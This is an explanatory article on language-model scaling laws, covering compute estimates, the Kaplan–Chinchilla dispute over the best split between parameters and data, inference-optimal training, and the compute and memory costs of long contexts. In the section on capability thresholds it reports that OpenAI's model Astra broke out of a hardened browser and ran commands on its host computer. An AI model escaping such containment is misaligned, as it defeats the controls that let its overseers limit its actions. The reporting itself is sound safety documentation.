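# Scaling laws for compute and context length in language models, before and after capability thresholds

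## What do scaling laws measure, and what counts as a capability threshold?

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measuring the error of each, and fitting a formula to the results. If the formula holds beyond the largest model they trained, they can use it to forecast how well a larger model will predict text before anyone builds it. Researchers disagree about whether the curves keep their shape once models can do something new, such as find security flaws without human help, partly because "scaling", "threshold" and "change" each have several meanings.

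### Prediction, loss and compute

A language model reads text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity that training maximizes as a sum of terms of the form log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ). Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, given the k tokens before it. Θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their count, N, ranges from millions to over a trillion. D, the number of tokens the model processes in training, includes repeats and often reaches trillions for current models. Context length is the number of tokens the model is processing at one time, input and output together, and the context window is the largest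 context length it accepts.

The loss is the average error in this prediction. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30 nats, and a probability of one gives zero. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 7.4 tokens. This number of tokens is the model's perplexity, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for the same quantity. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which was not used in training. The loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it into tokens, so losses measured with different test sets or tokenizers are not directly comparable.

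Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule of thumb that most later work uses to estimate training compute. To process a token, a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, for a total of 6N per training token. Training on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. It also omits a term that grows with context length, which can be ignored only when the context is short relative to the model's width.

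All of this describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Later stages have other goals. In supervised finetuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the model produces several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a checking program scores each one +1 or −1, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Because this stage rewards correct answers rather than prediction of the next token in an existing text, a model can improve at mathematics without any fall in its pretraining loss, and a law fitted to that loss will not reflect the gain.

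### The power law and its floor

The standard formula, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as its definition of a basic scaling law, is

L(X) = E + A · X^(−α)

Here X is the resource: parameters, tokens or compute. E is the loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The rest of the right-hand side is the excess loss. A sets its size, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it falls as X grows. As an invented example, let X be training compute, with E = 1.5 nats, A = 100 and α = 0.1.

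| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss (nats) | Loss (nats) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 2.50 | |
| 10²¹ | 0.79 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| 10²³ | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, anywhere on the curve. The absolute gain shrinks from row to row, but the proportional gain stays at 21%. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log X, so excess loss plotted against compute on log-log axes is a straight line with slope −α. The straight line means that multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts excess loss by the same percentage, so each added unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

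When a scaling law's exponent α is small, reducing the loss takes much more of the resource being scaled. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. That multiplier is 32 for an exponent of 0.2, 1,024 for 0.1, and about a million for 0.05.

The early formulas did not include a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before it reached zero. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later studies, including the 2022 work known as Chinchilla, added a constant because it fitted better, and interpreted it as the entropy, or unpredictability, of natural text. Training cannot remove this unpredictability because many sentences have several reasonable continuations.

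The floor matters for any claim that a curve has bent. The exponent is constant in the table above, but plotting the raw loss, without subtracting the 1.5 nats, gives a slope of about 0.037 between the first two rows and about 0.023 between the last two, so the line seems to flatten. Overestimating the floor can cause the opposite error, because it makes the excess loss look smaller and its proportional fall steeper. The floor, E, is estimated in the same fit as A and α rather than observed directly, and Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in one carries over to the others.

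The straight part of a scaling curve covers a limited range. The curve is flat when a model has so little data that it does hardly better than a best guess, and it flattens again as error nears its floor. The exponent describes the part in between, for one family of models over the range measured. A different training method or kind of text can change both the slope and the floor, and forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the largest model in the fit.

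### Three uses of "threshold"

In the strictest sense, a capability threshold is a score on a named test, fixed in advance, such as solving 80% of a given set of programming problems. The number is a convention. Raising it to 90% would increase the compute at which a family of models reaches the threshold, without changing any of the models.

In research on emergence, a capability threshold is the model size or amount of compute at which a score rises above chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, guessing earns 25%, and small models may stay near that level through several increases in size before the score climbs quickly. Van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, emerges beyond hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers have to find such a threshold by experiment,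 and its position may depend on how they score the answers.

Then there are the danger levels in AI developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework that ranks models by the harm they could enable. Its highest level in cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

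- it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The level depends on what a model can do, and neither condition involves parameters, tokens or FLOP, so a model that could do these things would qualify whatever its size. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical.

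That decision rested on several kinds of evidence, not on any single test score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Experts also watched the model break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. The definitions may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

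A newer proposal would define the threshold by loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI associates the first value with fluent conversation, the second with reliable step-by-step reasoning, and the third with models that began to resolve open problems in mathematics.

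Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable value. How large an improvement is depends on that value. The loss fell by 23%, from 0.99 to 0.76, but if the floor were 0.5, the excess loss would have fallen by 47%, from 0.49 to 0.26. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the readings come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, and notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

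### Five claims in one phrase

"Scaling changes at a threshold" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the next.

1. The loss exponent changes. The line of excess loss against compute has one slope below some point and another above it, which researchers call a break. To show this they need training runs from one family of models, on the same data and with the same method, at several scales on both sides of the point. They also need an estimate of the floor and enough repeated runs to tell a bend from noise.

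2. The test score jumps. The loss may go on falling along its old line while the share of problems solved rises from almost none to most of them over a small increase in scale. The evidence here is scores from models at closely spaced sizes, preferably with more than one way of marking the same answers.

3. The cost of running the model changes form. People may give a more capable model longer documents, or let it reason at length before it answers, and a term that was once negligible in the cost formula can become the largest. To test this, engineers count the operations, the memory use and the tokens behind each answer. Training curves do not settle it.

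4. The same ability becomes cheaper afterwards. This claim holds the score fixed and follows the compute, or the price, of the cheapest model that reaches it. It needs dated records for one unchanged test. A new method that gives the same loss for half the compute moves the whole line to the left and can leave its slope as it was.

5. Progress per year speeds up. Now the horizontal axis is the calendar. The evidence is a dated series on a consistent measure, along with figures for how fast spending on compute grew over the same years.

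Under the invented law from the table, annual progress can speed up while the exponent stays at 0.1. If a developer multiplies its training compute by four each year, the excess loss falls by about 13% a year. If the developer then starts multiplying it by ten each year, the excess loss falls by 21% a year. OpenAI's perplexity readings are similarly limited as evidence. They pair levels of loss with abilities, which is evidence about when test scores rise, but they cannot determine a scaling exponent unless the training compute of each model is also known.

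## How much training compute does a larger model need?

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes ten times the compute, a figure that follows from counting arithmetic operations. Training it to the lowest loss possible for the compute used takes nearer a hundred times, because the best amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. This estimate comes from experiments, and for two years the most influential experiments implied closer to 23 times.

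### Where 6ND comes from

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, the forward pass, in which the model processes the text, takes 2N FLOP per token, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes 4N. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers multiply lists of numbers by large tables of parameters. The forward pass uses each table once per token.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it performs two multiplications for each weight matrix, while the forward pass performs one of the same size. The first of the two computes the gradient for the matrix's parameters, and the second carries the error back to the previous layer.

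The approximation works well for models with short contexts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted each type of operation separately for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one, because the number of training tokens (D) matters as much as the number of parameters (N). OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twice as much.

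### Two answers on how to split a budget

A compute budget C fixes the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, so a developer who adds parameters has to train on fewer tokens. Researchers describe the best split with an exponent a, where the optimal N grows as C^a and the optimal D grows as C^(1−a).

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73, using models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that large models learn more from each token than small ones, and concluded that developers should train very large models and stop well before the loss levels off. With their exponent, ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Several developers followed this approach. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.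 Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated a in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of run, then picked out the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50.
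- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to locate the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs. This gave 0.46.

With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute is enough to train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. In these experiments it was about 20. If the exponent is a, compute grows as N^(1/a), so a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute when a is 0.5 and 23 times when a is 0.73. The projections below come from the first of the three methods, and the last two rows lie far beyond any model in the fit.

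| Parameters | Compute-optimal training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this result by training Chinchilla with about the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. However, Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. A smaller experiment controlled for more of these differences. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to their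 own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to the 2020 recommendation, with the same ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the best split

The single formula in the third method has separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor. A/N^α is the excess loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the excess loss from limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the runs. The compute-optimal split follows in four steps.

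1. The budget determines D once N is chosen, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β, which depends only on N.
2. At the lowest point of the curve, a small percentage change in N leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to log N and setting the result to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β.
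4. Taking the root gives N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), and then D_opt = C/(6·N_opt).

At the balance in step 2, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as training on 1% less text raises it. Zhao and Ren show that each budget has exactly one such point, and that the loss is lowest there, because the excess loss is a convex function of log N.

Step 4 also implies that the optimal model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). This exponent is one half when α and β are equal. If extra text reduces its share of the loss faster than extra parameters reduce theirs, β exceeds α and more of each increase in compute should go to model size.

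Putting the optimal N and D back into the formula shows that excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). For α and β near 0.35, the exponent is about −0.18, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

### Why the exponents disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely fallen when early readings were taken, and the loss was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues similarly attributes the 2020 allocation to the use of the early part of training runs that had not converged. Two studies from 2024 tested the learning-rate explanation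 and found that it accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. The 2020 study left out embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This omission matters mainly in small models. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the Chinchilla models that gives about 47 million embedding parameters for a model with a billion other parameters, under 5% of the total. For a model with only a million other parameters, it gives 4.7 million, over 80% of the total. The 2020 study's parameter count therefore grows faster than the true total as models get larger, which makes the fitted exponent too high.

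To check the size of the effect, they simulated 20 models that obeyed the Chinchilla law, over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, without counting the embedding parameters. The fitted exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

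Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tackled the question more directly by rebuilding the 2020 set-up and correcting it piece by piece. They used over 900 training runs, models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. Their starting point was higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had originally fitted 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters.

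| Set-up, each row adding to the one above unless noted | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

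The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understates compute by roughly 10% for the largest models in the study and roughly 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the 2020 set-up. This was longer than the whole optimal run for some small models, so those models seemed to need more text than they did. The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens also hurt small models, because a compute-optimal run updated their weights only a few hundred times. All of these errors were largest for small models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line.

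In the fourth row, which bears on the learning-rate explanation, matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. Runs with no decay agreed most closely with Chinchilla. With everything tuned, the best ratio on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter across all budgets, whereas it ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the reproduction of the 2020 method.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to uncounted parameters, while Porian and colleagues also had to change warmup and optimizer settings to close it. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence because they trained hundreds of models across much of the disputed range, whereas Pearce and Song relied mainly on simulation. Both studies put the corrected exponent close to 0.5.

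### Refitting the Chinchilla law

The exponent of 0.46 in Chinchilla's third estimate implied about 70 tokens per parameter for large models, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, using each point's position to find the model's size and compute, and its color to find the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually little text per parameter and refitted the formula to the other 240.

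| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each set of constants, strongly favored the new fit. The p-value was below 10⁻²³⁵ against the constants as printed in the 2022 paper, and 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ against more exact values from comments in the paper's source file. Much of that difference comes from rounding, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The 2022 team confirmed that the rest of the error came from fitting software that stopped too early. Early stopping also explains why the team's reported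 range for a was only 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The correction changes the optimum more as compute budgets grow. At 10²¹ FLOP, the original constants give an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the refit gives 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the optimum is 0.42 trillion parameters and 39 trillion tokens with the original constants, and 1.0 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens with the refit. The refit is uncertain this far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter are consistent with it at 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

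In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the data. They recalculated the sizes of the 50 Chinchilla models from the published dimensions of their layers, and none matched its published parameter count. The average gap was 7.4% and the largest was 15.2%. When they refitted the law with three plausible sets of parameter counts, the optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

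They also changed the models' parameter counts to see what it would take to overturn the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it steady across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio drift upward as budgets grew, and subtracting a fixed number made it drift downward, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count than of a large one's. Leaving out embeddings causes roughly this kind of error.

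This is good evidence that the ratio is robust to errors in the Chinchilla data. It is weaker evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio elsewhere, because the study only reanalyzes the original runs. Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that better data lowers the optimal ratio, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

### A worked budget

With the refitted constants and a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the first factor in the formula for N_opt is (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2,085.43))^(1/0.7136), or about 0.120. The second is (10²¹/6)^0.5126, or about 2.32 × 10¹⁰. Their product is 2.78 billion parameters. Dividing 10²¹ by six times that number gives 60 billion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. The table compares this split with four others that use the same amount of compute.

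| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 billion | 240 billion | 345 | 0.405 | 0.143 | 2.366 |
| 1.39 billion | 120 billion | 86 | 0.319 | 0.185 | 2.320 |
| 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 22 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 2.306 |
| 5.56 billion | 30 billion | 5.4 | 0.197 | 0.307 | 2.321 |
| 11.1 billion | 15 billion | 1.3 | 0.155 | 0.395 | 2.367 |

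For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the optimal model size. A model half or twice that size ends with about 0.015 nats more loss, and making up the difference would take about 18% more compute. At a quarter or four times the optimal size, it would take nearly twice the compute. The same constants suggest that a budget about 40% smaller, divided well between model size and training data, would have matched GPT-3's loss. This estimate is rough because GPT-3 used different text and a different tokenizer.

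### Smaller models, longer training

Many developers now deliberately train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Van Duijn and colleagues list 143 tokens per parameter for the smallest model in Meta's first Llama family, 286 for its successor of the same size, and about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays to run the model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes these small, long-trained models as inference-optimal, where inference means running a finished model.

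Zhao and Ren add training and inference compute. Training takes 6ND FLOP once, and generating each output token takes about 2N, so a model that generates Q tokens over its lifetime uses 6ND + 2NQ FLOP in total. A smaller model can reach the same loss with more training, so a developer can compare models of different sizes at equal loss. The figures below use the refitted constants to match the loss of 2.306 from the worked budget.

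| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per output token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 22 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10⁹ |
| 1.39 billion | 151 billion | 109 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10⁹ |
| 0.69 billion | 1.07 trillion | 1,540 | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁹ |

Halving the size of the compute-optimal model increases training compute by 26% and halves the compute needed for each output token. The smaller model uses less compute overall after about 93 billion output tokens. Halving the size again more than triples training compute, and this reduces total compute only beyond about 2.3 trillion output tokens. For a service expected to generate one trillion tokens, the middle model uses the least compute over its lifetime, at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP compared with 6.6 × 10²¹ for the compute-optimal model.

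Longer training can make up for a smaller model only to a point. Under the same constants, a model with fewer than about 0.41 billion parameters would never reach a loss of 2.306, however much text it was trained on, because its size alone would keep the loss above that level. These calculations assume that the formula still holds at more than a thousand tokens per parameter, and that equal loss means equal usefulness. Zhao and Ren caution that actual prices also depend on memory, communication between chips and how many requests a server can handle together.

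### When text runs out

Both the optimal ratio and longer training depend on having enough text. The Chinchilla projections call for 21 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters, and 216 trillion for one with 10 trillion. Longer training requires even more. In the comparison above, cutting the model to a quarter of its size raised the text requirement almost eighteenfold.

A developer who runs out of new training text can still enlarge the model, but the term B/D^β stops falling. Suppose the developer in the worked example has only 60 billion tokens, trains on each once, and raises compute a hundredfold to 10²³ FLOP. The model grows to 278 billion parameters and the loss falls to 2.106. With enough text, about a fifth of that compute (1.9 × 10²² FLOP) would have reached the same loss. With one pass over only 60 billion tokens, the loss cannot fall below 2.055 at any model size.

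Reading the same text several times recovers some of the loss. Zhao and Ren cite experiments in which each repeated pass improved the model, but by less than the one before. Chinchilla's training already included some repetition, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but only three quarters of its book collection. Since D counts repeats, a formula fitted to mostly fresh text will overestimate how much a model improves when its training repeats the data many times. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents on general web text (0.50) and code (0.53), and expected the result to carry over to other datasets as long as training stays within a single pass.

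### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of a dense model with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token, rather than on the total. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. That is the same as a dense model with 10 billion parameters and a tenth as much as a dense model with 100 billion. The computers that run the mixture-of-experts model still have to hold all 100 billion parameters in memory.

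The Chinchilla constants come from dense models, and neither the active nor the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model quite suits them. Using the active parameters ignores what the other experts contribute, while using the total treats the model as if every expert worked on every token. In an early attempt at a separate law, Clark and colleagues (2022) modeled loss as a function of model size and number of experts, and found that extra experts help less as the model gets larger. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that Clark's team, like the 2020 study, had trained every model on the same number of tokens, and so might have underestimated the benefit of extra experts. To choose between a dense model and a mixture of experts, a developer would need runs that vary active parameters, number of experts and amount of training text together, and would have to compare the full cost of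 training and serving at equal quality.

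## What does a longer context cost?

A language model does more computation for each successive token in a text because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. For a model with 70 billion parameters, these comparisons add little at a few thousand tokens. They equal the usual 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, at about the 53,000th token and take nearly 19 times that much at the millionth. The model also has to store data about every earlier token, and when it writes an answer, moving that data usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

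The worked example throughout is Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers.

### Attention, step by step

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information from one token to another. Each layer of Llama-3-70B runs 64 copies of this procedure, called heads, in parallel, and each head works with lists of 128 numbers. For every token, a head goes through four steps.

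1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by tables of parameters to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query, number by number, with the key of each token so far, adds up the products and divides by the square root of 128. This gives one score per token.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax. Two scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
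4. It averages the values of all those tokens using these weights.

The layer then joins the results of its 64 heads and multiplies them by another table of parameters. Each head outputs softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V hold all the keys and values so far, and d is the head dimension, here 128.

The rule of 2N FLOP per token covers the multiplications by parameters, but steps 2 and 4 use no parameters, so the rule leaves them out. Comparing a query with one key takes 128 multiplications and about 128 additions, or 2d FLOP, and adding one value to the average takes another 2d. A token at position s therefore needs

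attention FLOP = 4 × layers × query heads × head dimension × s

For Llama-3-70B, this is 4 × 80 × 64 × 128, or about 2.62 million FLOP for each token already in the context. Softmax adds less than 0.6% to that, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), which derives this model's resource use in detail. The parameters take 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion FLOP, at every position. The two amounts are equal at about position 53,400 (140 billion ÷ 2.62 million).

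| Position in the context | Parameter FLOP | Attention FLOP | Attention relative to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 0.07 |
| 53,400 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 |
| 128,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹² | 18.7 |

The crossing comes at a longer context in larger models, because parameter count grows with the square of the width, while attention compute grows only in proportion to the width. The same calculation puts the crossing at about 31,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B and 98,000 for Llama-3.1-405B.

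Total attention compute for a sequence is about half the attention compute at the last position times the number of tokens, so it grows with the square of the length. A sequence of 128,000 tokens takes 1.79 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the parameters and 2.15 × 10¹⁶ for attention. A sequence of a million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the parameters and 1.31 × 10¹⁸ for attention, so a text about eight times as long takes 37 times the compute overall.

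### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it runs all the tokens of the prompt through the model together. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the last.

A token at a given position needs the same arithmetic in prefill and decode, but the limiting resource differs. Singh calculates from Nvidia's specifications that the H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. During prefill, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode for a single user, it performs only two operations with each parameter it reads. A parameter takes up two bytes in the common 16-bit format, so the chip performs one operation per byte and uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

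*MosaicKV* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance, measured while Llama-3.1-8B was decoding with a context of 256,000 tokens on an Nvidia A800 chip. Attention used 90.5% of the available memory bandwidth, while the chip's general-purpose cores ran at about 10% of capacity.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, so its duration can be estimated from the FLOP count. Assuming a chip runs at 70% of its peak speed, Singh estimates that a 128,000-token prompt takes 57 seconds on one H100 and 25 seconds on the newer B200. At the same 70%, a million tokens would take about 15 minutes on one B200. Services can shorten the wait by splitting the work among many chips, but this does not reduce the number of operations.

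### The KV cache

During decode, the model needs the keys and values of every earlier token at every step. Servers avoid recomputing them by keeping them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, and rereading them for each new token. Its size is

cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with only 8 KV heads each, because groups of eight query heads share the same keys and values. For each token, every KV head stores one key and one value of 128 numbers each. In 16-bit format, that takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 GB, and one of a million tokens takes 328 GB. The parameters take another 140 GB. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, so after loading the model it has room for about 159,000 tokens of KV cache, shared among all the users it is serving.

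Saving the cache takes much less time than rebuilding it. Moving 42 GB over a standard connection between a processor and a chip takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 25 seconds to run the prefill again. Servers also reuse part of a cache when several prompts begin with the same text. In one of Singh's examples, 96,000 of a prompt's 128,000 tokens are already in the cache. Processing the rest takes 8.8 seconds, which is 35% of the full time for 25% of the tokens, because the new tokens must also attend to all the old ones.

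### Where the costs cross

The server reads all the parameters and the whole cache for each token it writes. Singh defines a crossover as the context length at which these two amounts are equal. For one user of Llama-3-70B, this is 140 GB of parameters divided by 327,680 bytes of cache per token, or about 427,000 tokens.

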